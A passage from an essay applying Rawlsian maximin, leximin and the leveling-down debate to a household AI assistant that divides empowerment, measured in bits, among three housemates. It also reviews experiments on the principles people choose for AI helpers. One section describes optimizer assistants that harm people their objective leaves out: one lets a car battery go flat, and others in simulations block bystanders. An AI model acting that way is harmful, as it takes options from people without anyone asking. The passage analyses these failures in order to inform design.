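| $\sqrt{b}$ | 1.48 | **1.67** | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| $1 - 2^{-b}$ | 0.64 | 0.79 | **0.83** | 0.75 |

On the last curve, the first bit is worth a half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on toward a ceiling of 1. Harsanyi's chooser then picks Plan 3, as leximin does. But a plan with the profile (1.1, 20, 20) would score 0.84 on this curve and beat Plan 3, whereas it would lose to Plan 3 under leximin. This fits Harsanyi's view that maximin gives sensible advice only where it roughly coincides with maximizing expected utility.

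Rawls's second premise, that people care little about gains above the minimum, amounts to a claim that the curve flattens early. Its plausibility depends on the size of the minimum. Plan 3 guarantees 2 bits, or four ways the month could go, and it would be strange not to care about the difference between that and the 64 ways Ben has under Plan 1. Rawls can say that his choosers care little because his principles already guarantee them the basic liberties, which they do not want to risk for economic gains. A maximin assistant guarantees only the highest minimum available. It would choose (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) over (0, 6, 6), although a tenth of a bit is hardly a satisfactory minimum. The premise therefore supports protecting a decent level of empowerment much more than it supports raising the lowest figure whatever its level.

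The third premise is that the alternatives may bring outcomes people could hardly accept. Rawls has in mind slavery, serfdom and other serious losses of liberty, which some people think the utility principle could justify. Empowerment of zero bits is equally grave if the figure covers a person's whole life, because someone whose actions make no difference to anything is in a worse position than most prisoners. If it covers only the car, the kitchen and the spare room for one month, Ana may be annoyed, but she still has her job, her friends and the option of moving out. Designers who rely on this premise therefore have to say how much of a person's life the measure covers.

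Empowerment also doesn't measure how good a person's possible outcomes are. Ana's single outcome under Plan 1 might be a pleasant month, and another person might have 6 bits because they can choose among 64 miserable ones. Maximin over empowerment therefore protects people from having no say, but not from everything they would find intolerable.

One kind of ignorance does carry over to an assistant, which may not know how much each person values an extra option. Harsanyi asks the chooser to imagine living each person's life with that person's own tastes, and he infers those tastes from the risks that person would take. Rawls objects that such choices show only an attitude to gambling. Harsanyi answers that they show how much a prize matters, as when someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. If an assistant cannot compare how much Ana values a second option with how much Ben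 values a sixty-fourth, it does not know which row of the table applies. That is a reason for caution on Ana's behalf, but not for giving her absolute priority.

### The argument without the gamble

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and he sets out to defend the first without using the second. An assistant's designers can also separate them. The assistant could rank plans by Ana's prospects because she is the least empowered, and still assess those prospects by ordinary expected value. It would then let her fly to Chicago. Harsanyi's everyday examples count against maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and against deriving fairness from that rule, but not directly against priority for the worst-off.

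Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, attributes the conflict between Rawls and Harsanyi to different moral ideals, not a technical disagreement about decision theory. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express impersonality because they merge everyone's utility into one total. Rawls's choice without probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. On this view, whether to allow probabilities behind the veil is a moral decision about what the veil should represent.

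Rawls gave reciprocity a larger role in his late book *Justice as Fairness*. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that the benchmark in that book is an equal division of income and wealth. Departures from equality are fair if they are to everyone's advantage compared with that division. Plan 4 is the equal division in the shared house. Compared with it, Plan 1 gives Ben four more bits and Chloe two more, and takes away both of Ana's. Plan 2 gives Ben and Chloe two more each at the cost of one of Ana's. Plan 3 gives them one more each and costs her nothing. Ana therefore has a complaint against Plans 1 and 2 that nobody has against Plan 3, and no one has to imagine a gamble to see it. (She doesn't gain from Plan 3 either, so someone who insisted on a benefit for everyone would stay at Plan 4.)

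The argument depends heavily on the benchmark. If the house had been living under Plan 2, and the housemates measured gains and losses from there, Plan 3 would take a little from both Ben and Chloe, and they would be the ones complaining. Otsuka reports the objection to starting from the status quo, which is that existing holdings reflect luck and past injustice, and these give some people more bargaining power than others. In a house, the present arrangement may reflect only who moved in first. The choice of a reference policy raised the same difficulty in the bystander simulations. Rawls's answer is at least principled, and it gives the strongest support in his work for Plan 3.

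### Empowerment as a primary good

Rawls compares people by their shares of what he calls primary goods, rather than by how satisfied they are. Primary goods are things that a rational person wants whatever else they want. His list includes rights and liberties, opportunities, powers that come with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He needs such a list because people behind the veil of ignorance do not know their own aims, so they have to judge a society by the all-purpose means it would give them rather than by how well it would satisfy those aims.

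Empowerment fits this description almost by definition. An assistant that does not know people's goals is in much the same position as someone behind the veil. Empowerment also avoids a problem Rawls saw in equalizing satisfaction. If Ben can be happy only with the car, the spare room and an expensive kitchen, a rule that equalized satisfaction would give him more than Ana because his tastes are more expensive. His empowerment does not depend on his tastes, because it measures how many outcomes he can bring about.

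Rawls sets aside natural primary goods, such as health, vigor and intelligence, because social institutions do not distribute them directly, whereas empowerment also reflects these goods. A broken leg lowers Ana's empowerment just as losing the car does, so an assistant that follows maximin would try to make up for both. This may be an advantage, but it means the assistant tries to meet claims that Rawls's principle was never meant to cover.

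Another difference is that bits put everything on one scale. Rawls needs an index to set how much income makes up for how much authority, and critics have long asked how to construct it. Empowerment needs no separate index, since a choice of four cars and a choice of four rooms both count as 2 bits. But the description of the world then sets the weights implicitly, and a designer can make that description finer or coarser.

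### Institutions, liberties and single acts

The difference principle applies to what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions taken together. It compares the whole-life prospects of representative members of social positions, such as unskilled workers. The assistant in the shared house compares three named people over one month. Rawls says that social justice is not a matter of allocating amounts of something at will among given individuals, but the assistant does something very close to that.

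One objection to the restriction is that if Rawls's point is that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, it seems to hold for a month in a shared house as much as for a constitution. But the restriction also protects his principle from its most obvious counterexample. He admits that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He also gives a numerical version, in which one option yields 0 or $n$, the other yields $1/n$ or 1, and maximin selects the second for every $n$. At $n = 1{,}000$, it gives up a possible 1,000 to raise the minimum by a thousandth. Rawls concedes that at some point this becomes irrational. He answers that such cases cannot arise in a society with equal liberties, fair opportunity and a competitive economy, where the gains of the better-off tend to spread.

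Nothing comparable restricts a household assistant's options. It might well face a choice in which Ana gains a hundredth of a bit and Ben loses five bits, just because the spare key is in his coat. The same structure appears in Harsanyi's cases of giving medicine or education to someone who can benefit only slightly. So anyone who extends the principle from institutions to single acts gives up the only reply Rawls offers here to the extreme trade-offs.

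A middle position is that a rule built into a product used by millions of households may be more like an institution, even though a plan for one house is not one. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports a dispute about what belongs to the basic structure. Some philosophers include only legally coercive institutions, which leaves out private companies. Others judge by how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. On the second view, a widely used assistant could fall under the principle, and the rule would be judged by its effect on people's prospects over years, across all the homes that use it. Ana's loss this month might be acceptable if the rule as a whole served people in her position well.

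The order of Rawls's principles creates a further difficulty, because a measure of empowerment in bits combines kinds of control that his principles treat separately. Equal basic liberties come first, so no economic benefit to the worst-off can justify unequal liberties. Fair equality of opportunity comes second, and the difference principle third. Being able to leave the house, speak freely or keep others out of one's room resembles a basic liberty. Access to the car resembles wealth, and the authority to set the house rules resembles the powers of an office. If locking Ana in her room on Sundays and taking away her turn with the car each reduce her empowerment by one bit, the sum rule, maximin and leximin all treat the two losses alike. Rawls would forbid the first and judge the second by how it affects the least advantaged.

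In the bystander simulations, the assistant that could freeze a person interfered with something like freedom of movement, while the one that pushed boxes competed for space. A Rawlsian designer would rule out freezing people before comparing total or minimum empowerment. Leximin would then rank only the remaining plans, so it would play a smaller part in the design than one might first expect from the analogy with Rawls.

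### Van Parijs and real freedom

The closest precedent for leximin over empowerment comes from the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argues that having the right to do something does not make a person free to do it if they lack the means. In his account, a society is free if it has a well-enforced system of rights, if each person owns themselves under that system, and if each person has the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever they might want. He applies leximin to the third condition. The person with the least opportunity should have at least as much as the person with the least would have under any other feasible arrangement, and the same then applies to the next person up.

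With the word "might", Van Parijs includes opportunities for things a person may never want, as the empowerment measures do. If freedom instead meant being able to do what one actually wants, people could become freer by wanting less, and an oppressor could make them freer by persuading them to want less.

To measure opportunity, he values external resources roughly by what other people would give up for them, as competitive prices do, whereas an assistant that ranks profiles in bits counts reachable outcomes. Unlike that assistant, he also gives security and self-ownership a soft priority over opportunity, so a large gain in opportunity can justify a minor breach of either. He recommends a policy for a whole society, the highest unconditional basic income that it can sustain. People decide for themselves how to use a basic income, while an assistant that arranges the car, the kitchen and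 the spare room makes many of the decisions about how people's means are used.

### What people choose for others, and for themselves

Experiments can partly show whether ordinary people would accept such a rule. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people recruited online in the United States to choose one drink for two hotel guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one table the pairs were (3, 4), (5, 8), (4, 11) and (2, 12). Maximin selects the second drink, maximizing the sum selects the third, choosing the most even split selects the first, and choosing the highest single figure selects the fourth. Each participant made 20 such choices, and the researchers worked out which of the four rules best described that person's choices.

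The decision-maker was a human manager in some versions and a robot in others. In one version, the participant was one of the guests but did not know which. Each version had between 33 and 36 participants.

| Who chooses, and for whom | Maximin | Sum | Highest single figure | Most even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager, two guests | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Robot, two guests | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
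| Robot, two friends | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Robot, two strangers | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Manager, participant is one of the guests | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% |

Maximin best described the choices of most people who chose for others. Behind the veil that share fell to about half, and some participants began to treat the choice as a gamble, one remarking that "one of us might as well be very happy". The groups were small and an overall test found no significant difference between them, so the drop is only suggestive. It runs against Rawls, who expected the veil to make people more protective of the worst position, but the participants had no money at stake and no drink was intolerable.

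In a second experiment, participants served the same two guests two or three times. Maximin best described between 38% and 62% of their choices when each drink was considered separately. When each guest's enjoyment was totaled over the series, it best described 87% of the people who served two drinks and 71% of those who served three. Many participants seem to have been willing to favor one guest in one round and make it up to the other later.

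These results are stronger evidence of concern for the worse-off guest than of absolute priority for that guest. Someone who gave the lower figure four times the weight of the higher one would also choose the second drink in the table above. All the figures were positive and small, so nobody had to impose a large loss on one guest for a tiny gain to the other.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested how the veil of ignorance affects the principle people choose for an AI assistant. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, each in a field with more or fewer trees, and most believed that the other three players were human. Each participant chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping players in the better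 fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and a control group chose afterward.

The odds ratios below compare the two groups. A ratio of 2.6 means the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil.

| Study | Participants analyzed | Version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
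| 3 | 707 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants know the others are bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 196 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | no significant effect |

The first ratio is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the larger studies are a better guide. The null result in study 5 suggests that the wording mattered. Participants in that study still saw bar charts of who would get what, but the study did not describe any option as helping the disadvantaged.

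The researchers then assigned each participant a new field and asked again. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to lose by that principle. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to it, compared with 30% of the control group. When people who had chosen to maximize the harvest stood to lose by that choice, only 29% and 33% of the two groups kept to it. An assistant's designers have reason to value stable choices, since a rule that people abandon when their circumstances change would be hard to maintain.

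Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness drove the choices more than fear of getting a bad field. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. The effect also persisted when participants knew that the other players were bots, and it is hard to owe fairness to a bot. Self-protection may therefore have played a larger part than the percentages suggest.

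The veil seems to have opposite effects in the two experiments, making people favor the worst-off more in Weidinger's and less in Gates's. The comparison groups explain much of this. Weidinger's control group knew their own positions and could favor themselves, while Gates's other participants were outsiders with nothing to gain. A veil removes the temptation to be selfish, but it also makes people consider a gamble over their own position, which outsiders don't face. Designers who want to know what people consider fair between Ana, Ben and Chloe may therefore do better to ask a disinterested outsider than someone who could end up as any of the three.

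Such experiments can show which rules people find acceptable and whether they stand by them, which matters for a product that affects many people with different values. They cannot show that a rule is right, and Weidinger and colleagues agree that this evidence does not settle the moral question. Their participants chose between only two principles, for a bonus of at most £1.50, and in the real-time game the assistant mainly helped the two players in the poorer fields rather than the poorest alone. Choosing that assistant over one that maximized the total harvest is compatible with maximin, with giving extra weight to the worse-off, or with maximizing the total subject to a guaranteed minimum, which people preferred in some earlier experiments on income.

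Neither experiment measured empowerment. Gates and colleagues used enjoyment, and Weidinger and colleagues used trees that counted toward a payment. People might accept one guest getting a worse drink but refuse to leave one housemate with no say in anything. Or they might care less about unused options than about drinks. A direct test would have to give participants control over different numbers of outcomes and ask them, both as outsiders and behind a veil of ignorance, how an assistant should share that control.

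## The leveling-down objection

Critics often complain that rules favoring the worst-off would drag everyone else down to the same level. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection, although it was originally aimed at a different view. Parfit (1995) named the objection in *Equality or Priority?* and directed it at people he calls telic egalitarians, who believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. If they are right, anything that removes an inequality makes the world better in one way. A flood might destroy whatever the better-off own beyond what everyone else has, or someone might blind all the sighted people and leave the blind as they were. Telic egalitarians have to find something good in both cases, even though nobody gains.

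The move from Plan 3 to Plan 4 has the same structure. Ben and Chloe lose one bit each, and Ana still has 2. Parfit counts having fewer opportunities as a way of being worse off, so the objection applies to options as well as income and health.

Few egalitarians think that equality is the only thing that matters, so most can agree that Plan 4 is worse overall. The objection is the stronger claim that nothing about Plan 4 is good. Temkin denies this in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect, its inequality, than a world where everyone is, though he would not blind anybody to remove that inequality.

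### How much weight equality can have

Parfit calls people moderate egalitarians if they think that whenever an inequality is worse for nobody, its benefits outweigh its badness. This view is less arbitrary than it sounds, because an inequality that harms nobody can only come from somebody's gain, and a large inequality requires a large gain.

Suppose a moderate scores each plan in the shared house by its total, minus $w$ for every bit by which someone falls short of the best-off person. Plan 3 scores $8 - w$, because only Ana falls short, by one bit, and Plan 4 scores 6. Plan 3 beats Plan 4 if $w$ is below 2, and it beats the other two plans if $w$ is above 0.5. Between those weights, equality affects the choice but doesn't justify the move to Plan 4.

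The range shrinks in larger groups. If $n+1$ people start at the same level and one of them gains one bit, the total rises by 1 and the shortfalls rise by $n$. The gain then counts as a change for the worse unless $w$ is below $1/n$, so a moderate who wants to approve of it in a group of any size has to let $w$ fall to zero. Parfit, who credits a case of this kind to Shelly Kagan, answers that comparing people with the average is more plausible than comparing them with the best-off person. On that measure, the shortfalls in the example add up to less than one bit. *Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* argues that if we measure inequality by adding up individual complaints, the objection limits inequality to a minimal weight, even for people who also value other things.

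Parfit (2012) argues that moderate egalitarians can reach the right overall verdict and still be mistaken, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. This matters a great deal in philosophy but less to the designers of an assistant, which acts only on the overall ranking. A small weight on equality that never changes the assistant's choice of plan therefore does Ben and Chloe no harm.

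### The premise behind the objection

If Plan 4 is better for nobody, it is hard to see how it could be better in any way. Temkin traces much of the objection's force to the premise that one situation can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone, which he calls the Slogan. To rule out any merit in Plan 4, the Slogan must apply to every respect in which plans can differ, not only to which plan is better overall.

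Temkin offers two main counterexamples. The first is Parfit's non-identity problem. A generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have children a few years later, who would be different people. Depletion is better for the parents and not worse for the children they have now, who would otherwise never exist. Most people think depletion is the worse policy, even though it is worse for nobody. In the second example, sinners fare better in the afterlife than saints, who get exactly what they deserve. Giving the sinners only what they deserve would benefit nobody, but many people would think it an improvement.

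Defenders of the premise could say that undeserved good fortune is bad for someone in a broader sense. Temkin replies that egalitarians could then say the same about inequality, and the premise would no longer count against them. Parfit thinks this would be hard for egalitarians to claim. If people you never hear of are better off than you, it would not be better for you if they were as badly off as you.

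Others have tried to defend the objection more directly. Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan and argues that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be understood as good for people, but equality of outcome cannot. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) gives up the Slogan and bases the objection on whether an ideal ties value to individuals in a particular way. Desert might pass such a test, because what a sinner deserves depends on what that sinner did.

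The same three people exist under every plan for the shared house, so the non-identity problem has little bearing on it. A version of the premise limited to fixed groups would still cover Plans 3 and 4. The saints and sinners example is a better reason to doubt the premise. It makes it plausible that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone, but not that equal empowerment can make an outcome better in this way. Parfit thinks the premise has less force than the objection it is meant to support. He finds the objection strong but not decisive, which seems about right.

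Temkin also reports an argument by Ingmar Persson that people who give priority to the worse-off have abandoned the spirit of the Slogan too. They think an outcome is better if a benefit goes to a worse-off person than if a benefit of the same size goes to someone better off. Leximin also favors the worse-off person in this way, so its supporters cannot say that a plan's value depends only on how much people gain in total. They can still accept the Slogan itself, because leximin never ranks one plan above another unless someone has more under the higher-ranked plan.

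### What the rules say about Plans 3 and 4

Parfit found three incompatible answers in Rawls to the question of whether one person may gain when the other neither gains nor loses. They correspond to three different rules for the house:

| Rule | Plans 3 and 4 | Corresponding answer in Rawls |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | Plan 4 is better | Prefer an equal division unless another makes both people better off |
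| Maximin | Tie | A diagram that puts both outcomes on one indifference line |
| Leximin | Plan 3 is better | The difference principle is compatible with efficiency |

The objection therefore counts fully against a rule that minimizes the gap. It doesn't apply to leximin, which satisfies strong Pareto and so forbids leveling down. It applies partly to maximin, which permits leveling down but doesn't recommend it.

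Parfit thinks the efficient answer is Rawls's real view. People behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to be the better-off, and they would not give up their own possible gains just to limit other people's. Rawls could be careless about this because he often assumed that positions in a society are "close-knit," meaning that no group's position can change without changing everyone else's. In the house, however, Ben and Chloe's extra bits can be added or removed while Ana's figure stays at 2, so the assistant's designers have to pick one of the three answers.

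Leximin escapes the objection because it responds to how little Ana has, whether or not anyone has more. Parfit compares this kind of concern to the difficulty of breathing at high altitude, which would be just as great if nobody lived lower down. But he thinks that if comparisons between people do not matter in themselves, it is difficult to explain why the smallest benefit to the worst-off should outweigh any benefit to others. He suggests bringing equality back as the benchmark, much as Rawls's late argument from reciprocity does.

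### Why a tie matters in an optimizer

A person who thought Plans 3 and 4 equally good would probably still choose Plan 3 out of goodwill. An optimizer, a system that searches for the highest-scoring plan, has no goodwill. If it scores each plan by the lowest figure for any housemate, then (2, 3, 3), (2, 2, 2) and (2, 20, 20) all score 2, and its choice among them depends on something unrelated to the housemates, perhaps the order in which the program lists its plans.

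Usually a small penalty also breaks the tie the wrong way. Suppose Ben and Chloe's extra bits come from the car, which Ana never drives, and the designers subtract a thousandth of a point for the electricity that charges it. Plan 3 now scores 1.999 and Plan 4 scores 2, so the assistant lets the battery go flat, which makes Ben and Chloe worse off even though nobody told it to. In the bystander simulations, assistants blocked people whom their objective left out, and maximin leaves out everyone above the minimum in much the same way. It protects them only once they fall to Ana's level, so if Ben has 20 bits, he can lose 18 of them before the score changes.

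Leximin closes this gap if the assistant takes the electricity into account only when two plans have the same three figures. Designers who need a single number for training might instead add a hundredth of the total to the lowest figure. Plan 3 would then score 2.08 and Plan 4 would score 2.06, a difference large enough to outweigh the electricity used, so the assistant would keep the car charged. This only approximates leximin, since a gain of more than 101 bits for Ben would outweigh a loss of one bit for Ana.

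### Taking much to give little

Ben and Chloe also lose one bit each in the move from Plan 2 to Plan 3, but Ana gains one, so the move is not leveling down even though the total falls from 9 to 8. Parfit's eyesight examples illustrate the difference. Suppose everyone is born a twin, one twin in each pair is always blind, and surgeons can transplant one eye from the sighted twin to the blind one. Parfit is inclined to think that a policy of such transplants would be justified. Destroying the sighted twin's eyes would also make the pair equal, but it would not help the blind twin.

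He also gives a numerical case in which two halves of the world know nothing of each other, with one half at 100 and the other at 200. If both were at 140 instead, one half would gain 40 and the other would lose 60. Anyone who prefers the second state accepts a lower total, but the gain to the worse-off half is at least a reason to accept it. There is no such reason to move from Plan 3 to Plan 4.

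Critics often confuse leveling down with lowering the better-off to help the worst-off, partly because both narrow the gap and reduce the total. A critic who judges plans by the total will regard both as waste. Defenders of equality have added to the confusion. According to Parfit, they often assumed that a move toward equality would benefit the worse-off, and so they overlooked the cases where it would not. Some cases are also close to the border. Leximin ranks (2.01, 2.01, 2.01) above (2, 3, 3), which resembles leveling down because the worst-off person gains only 0.01 while the other two each lose 0.99.

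The two complaints are worth keeping separate because they need different arguments. The leveling-down objection is that a plan benefits nobody, so it doesn't apply when Ana gains even a hundredth of a bit. A critic would then have to argue that her gain is too small to justify the losses to others, which is a serious but separate objection to leximin.

### Power as a partly relative good

All this assumes that we can lower one person's empowerment without changing anyone else's. Often we can't, because how much one person can do depends on how much other people can do. Parfit mentions being in someone else's power as one of the bad effects of inequality, and people can care about those effects without valuing equality for its own sake.

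Philosophers discuss such cases under the heading of positional goods, a term the economist Fred Hirsch coined in 1976. According to Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025), Hirsch meant scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as Old Masters, suburban land and leadership jobs. Philosophers now mostly follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). Brighouse's *More on Positional Goods* (2004) gives the definition from an earlier version of that paper: a good is positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution. Taking some of it from those with the most can then make those with the least absolutely better off.

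Devon Cass (2023) includes political influence among the positional goods. For example, suppose three housemates vote on a yes-or-no question, and Ben has three votes while Ana and Chloe have one each. Ben always decides the result, so he has 1 bit of empowerment over it and they have none. Multiplying everyone's votes by ten would change nothing, but taking away two of Ben's votes would give Ana and Chloe a say. If each person expects the other two to vote at random, a single vote then settles the matter half the time, which gives each of them about 0.19 bits. The total drops from 1 bit to 0.57, so the sum rule ranks equal votes below leaving Ben in charge, even though Ana and Chloe gain from the change.

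Not everyone accepts that this justifies lowering the top. *Priority and Position* regards the argument from positional goods as the strongest available case for egalitarianism but denies that it gives any robust reason to level down. Tyssedal considers Brighouse and Swift's claim about leveling down false and thinks Hirsch's emphasis on fixed supply helps to explain why. An example shows how it might. If two people apply for one job and the better-qualified one loses her certificates, the other gets the job. He is better off because something scarce has passed from her to him, which is odd to call leveling down.

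### The key to Ana's room

The same point holds when no one is competing for a scarce good. Suppose Ben holds the only key to Ana's room. If she can get in, she has four ways to spend the evening, or 2 bits of empowerment. If he has locked the door, her evening turns out the same whatever she tries, so she has 0 bits. Ben has eight other options, and being able to lock the door or leave it open doubles them to sixteen, or 4 bits. Chloe has 4 bits either way.

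Let $p$ be the probability that Ben locks the door, whatever Ana is planning. Her choice then takes effect with probability $1 - p$, and the channel capacity is

$$(1 - p)\log_2 4 = 2(1 - p) \text{ bits}.$$

If the assistant takes Ben's key and leaves the door open, Ana has the full 2 bits and Ben drops to 3. She gains $2p$ bits and he loses one.

| Chance that Ben locks the door | Profile with Ben's key | Profile without it | Sum rule | Leximin |
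|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 4, 4) | (2, 3, 4) | keep the key | keep the key |
| 1/4 | (1.5, 4, 4) | (2, 3, 4) | keep the key | take the key |
| 1/2 | (1, 4, 4) | (2, 3, 4) | tie | take the key |
| 3/4 | (0.5, 4, 4) | (2, 3, 4) | take the key | take the key |

In the bottom three rows, removing one of Ben's options raises Ana's figure, so this is not leveling down. (With the four evenings as the only goals and an exponent of 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives Ana 0 bits instead of 1 when $p$ is one half, so she gains even more by their measure.) Taking an option from the better-off person protects the worse-off person when that option is a power over whether someone else's choices take effect. Ben's freedom to paint his own room gives him no such power, so taking it away would not change Ana's figure. An assistant can tell the two cases apart by recomputing her figure with the option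 removed. It doesn't need a separate preference for equality, because the profile already includes the benefit to Ana.

The top row, where Ben is kind and never locks the door, is more troubling. By these figures, taking his key is leveling down, so leximin forbids it. Ana may disagree, because she can get into her room only as long as Ben stays kind. The calculation averages over what Ben is likely to do, so it leaves out his unused power to lock her out. Designers could instead compute her figure assuming he does his worst, which would give her 0 bits if he has the key and 2 if he doesn't. But at his worst Ben could also block the kitchen door with a chair, so an assistant that always made this assumption would end up taking away ordinary objects such as chairs.

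### Options that are Ben's by right

An older objection to taking anything from Ben applies whether or not Ana gains. As Parfit describes it, the philosopher Robert Nozick holds that most goods already belong to someone, so it is a mistake to ask how best to distribute them. On this view, justice depends on how people came to have what they have. A list of how well off everyone is leaves that out, and so does a profile in bits. If Ben bought the car with his own savings, the assistant's table doesn't show that, and Plan 3 may give Ana a turn with a car the assistant had no right to share.

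In Nozick's best-known example, each fan freely pays the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain twenty-five cents to see him play, and he becomes rich. Nozick asks what third parties could complain about, since they still have their own shares. Temkin thinks much of the example's appeal comes from the assumption that nobody else is worse off. Suppose Chamberlain's wealth pushes up the price of housing, food and medical care until other people can no longer afford them. Nozick would presumably still say that no injustice had occurred, but Temkin suspects many readers would no longer be confident of that. Ben's key resembles this second version, since his holding it reduces what Ana can do.

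Parfit replies that claims of entitlement do not settle how we should design our institutions. If manna falls onto one person's land, that alone doesn't make it theirs. But he allows that such claims may have force within an existing scheme of rules or agreements, and a household assistant always works within one. Ben has a receipt for the car, and the three of them have signed a lease. The objection is therefore stronger against the assistant than against Parfit's egalitarians, who are asking what the rules of ownership should be.

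An egalitarian can accept this and treat rights as one more value to weigh, as Parfit suggests for people who believe they have a right to keep their own organs. Designers who take rights more strictly would treat them like Rawls's basic liberties and rule out any plan that violates one. Either way, they need to know who is entitled to what, and Ana has entitlements as well as Ben. If he owns the house and she rents a room, he may well have a right to keep a spare key for emergencies, but the lease would not normally let him lock her out.

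## When one person's options are hard or impossible to raise

Leximin lets an assistant take options from Ben and Chloe whenever that gives Ana more, however little she gains. How much they lose therefore depends on how easily the assistant can raise her figure. If raising it takes enormous effort, all the effort goes to her, and she becomes a resource sink. If nothing can raise it, maximin gives no guidance, because it ranks all plans that leave her figure unchanged equally. If a plan would help everyone else but slightly lower her figure, she in effect has a veto over it. Leximin fixes only the lack of guidance, though people often group all three failures under the complaint that maximin is extreme.

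### Forty hours for two bits

Suppose the assistant has 40 hours to spend. Ana starts with 1 bit and gains 0.05 bits for each hour spent on her, perhaps because she is relearning everything after a serious injury. Ben and Chloe start with 3 bits each and gain a whole bit per hour. Under maximin, Ana gets all 40 hours and reaches 3 bits, while Ben and Chloe forgo 40 bits between them. If the assistant had more time, leximin would raise all three together, and each further bit for everyone would take 22 hours, 20 of them for Ana.

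The figure of 40 bits makes the waste look worse than it is. Shared equally, those bits would leave Ben and Chloe with 23 each, or about eight million outcomes, and the last few million would be of little use to anyone. If the first bit is worth a half, the second a quarter, and so on, someone maximizing total value would still give Ana 32 of the 40 hours and Ben and Chloe four each, for a profile of (2.6, 7, 7). Giving Ana most of the effort is therefore easy to defend. Giving her all of it is much harder to defend, because the last eight hours would raise her only from 2.6 bits to 3, while splitting them between Ben and Chloe would take each of them from 8 outcomes to 128.

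The economists who first raised the objection used more lopsided cases. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), Arrow imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else falls into poverty. Maximin would apparently require them. In Harsanyi's education case, a society of two people has met both their material needs and has resources left over. It can teach higher mathematics to one, who is exceptionally gifted and longs to learn it, or pay for remedial training for the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces. The difference principle favors the remedial training.

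Harsanyi calls the second person's gain trivial, but this is partly his own valuation. Someone who can dress without help can decide when to get up and go out, so learning to tie shoelaces may add more empowerment than he implies. But we can easily change the case so that the gain is tiny, and maximin still gives the same answer.

Arrow thinks Rawls's reply, that such cases do not arise in a close-knit society, is clearly false. A government can cut both welfare payments and income tax for the highest earners, which benefits the rich at the expense of the poor. He adds that if everyone's satisfaction did rise and fall together, as the reply implies, maximin and the sum rule would recommend the same policies, so the choice between them would not matter.

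### When nothing can raise her figure

Suppose Ana is unconscious for the month and has 0 bits under every plan. Maximin ranks (0, 6, 6) and (0, 0, 0) equally, so an assistant following it has no reason to help Ben or Chloe, or even to avoid harming them. Plans 3 and 4 tied in the same way, but with much less at stake.

Leximin can still rank the plans because it satisfies separability. Ana's fixed figure has no influence, so the assistant ranks plans as if it were looking after only Ben and Chloe. That seems right, and it is a strong reason to prefer leximin to maximin in any system that will meet people it cannot help.

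Leximin solves this problem only if nothing can raise Ana's figure. If 40 hours of therapy would raise it by a thousandth of a bit, leximin assigns all 40 hours to the therapy, but if the therapy would do nothing, Ben and Chloe get every hour. How the assistant spends its time therefore depends on whether the therapy's effect is tiny or zero, and doctors often cannot tell which.

### The smallest loss

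Even when Ana's empowerment is hard to raise, it may be easy to lower. Suppose Ana has 1 bit and Ben and Chloe have 3 bits each. Ben and Chloe want building work that would raise them to 10 bits each, but the noise would lower Ana to 0.99. Maximin and leximin both rank (1, 3, 3) above (0.99, 10, 10), and would still rule out the work if a thousand neighbors also gained from it. As long as Ana has the least under every available plan, an assistant following either rule in effect chooses the plan that gives her the most empowerment.

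The assistant can often lift Ana's veto by making up her loss. At 0.05 bits per hour, 12 minutes of extra help restores the hundredth of a bit she loses, so the building work combined with that help is acceptable under leximin. The resource sink makes the veto harder to lift this way, but not impossible. The veto is absolute only if nothing the assistant can do will raise Ana's figure. Then she gains nothing from having priority, and Ben and Chloe may still lose a great deal.

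A designer might prefer to protect people with a constraint, such as a ban on lowering anyone's empowerment. This is stricter than maximin because it can rule out every plan, while maximin always ranks some plan highest. Even doing nothing can violate the ban, for example if the food runs out while the assistant stands still. Heitzig and Potham consider requiring that their measure of long-term human power never fall, but warn that an assistant might be unable to comply.

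### Injury, infancy and poor choices

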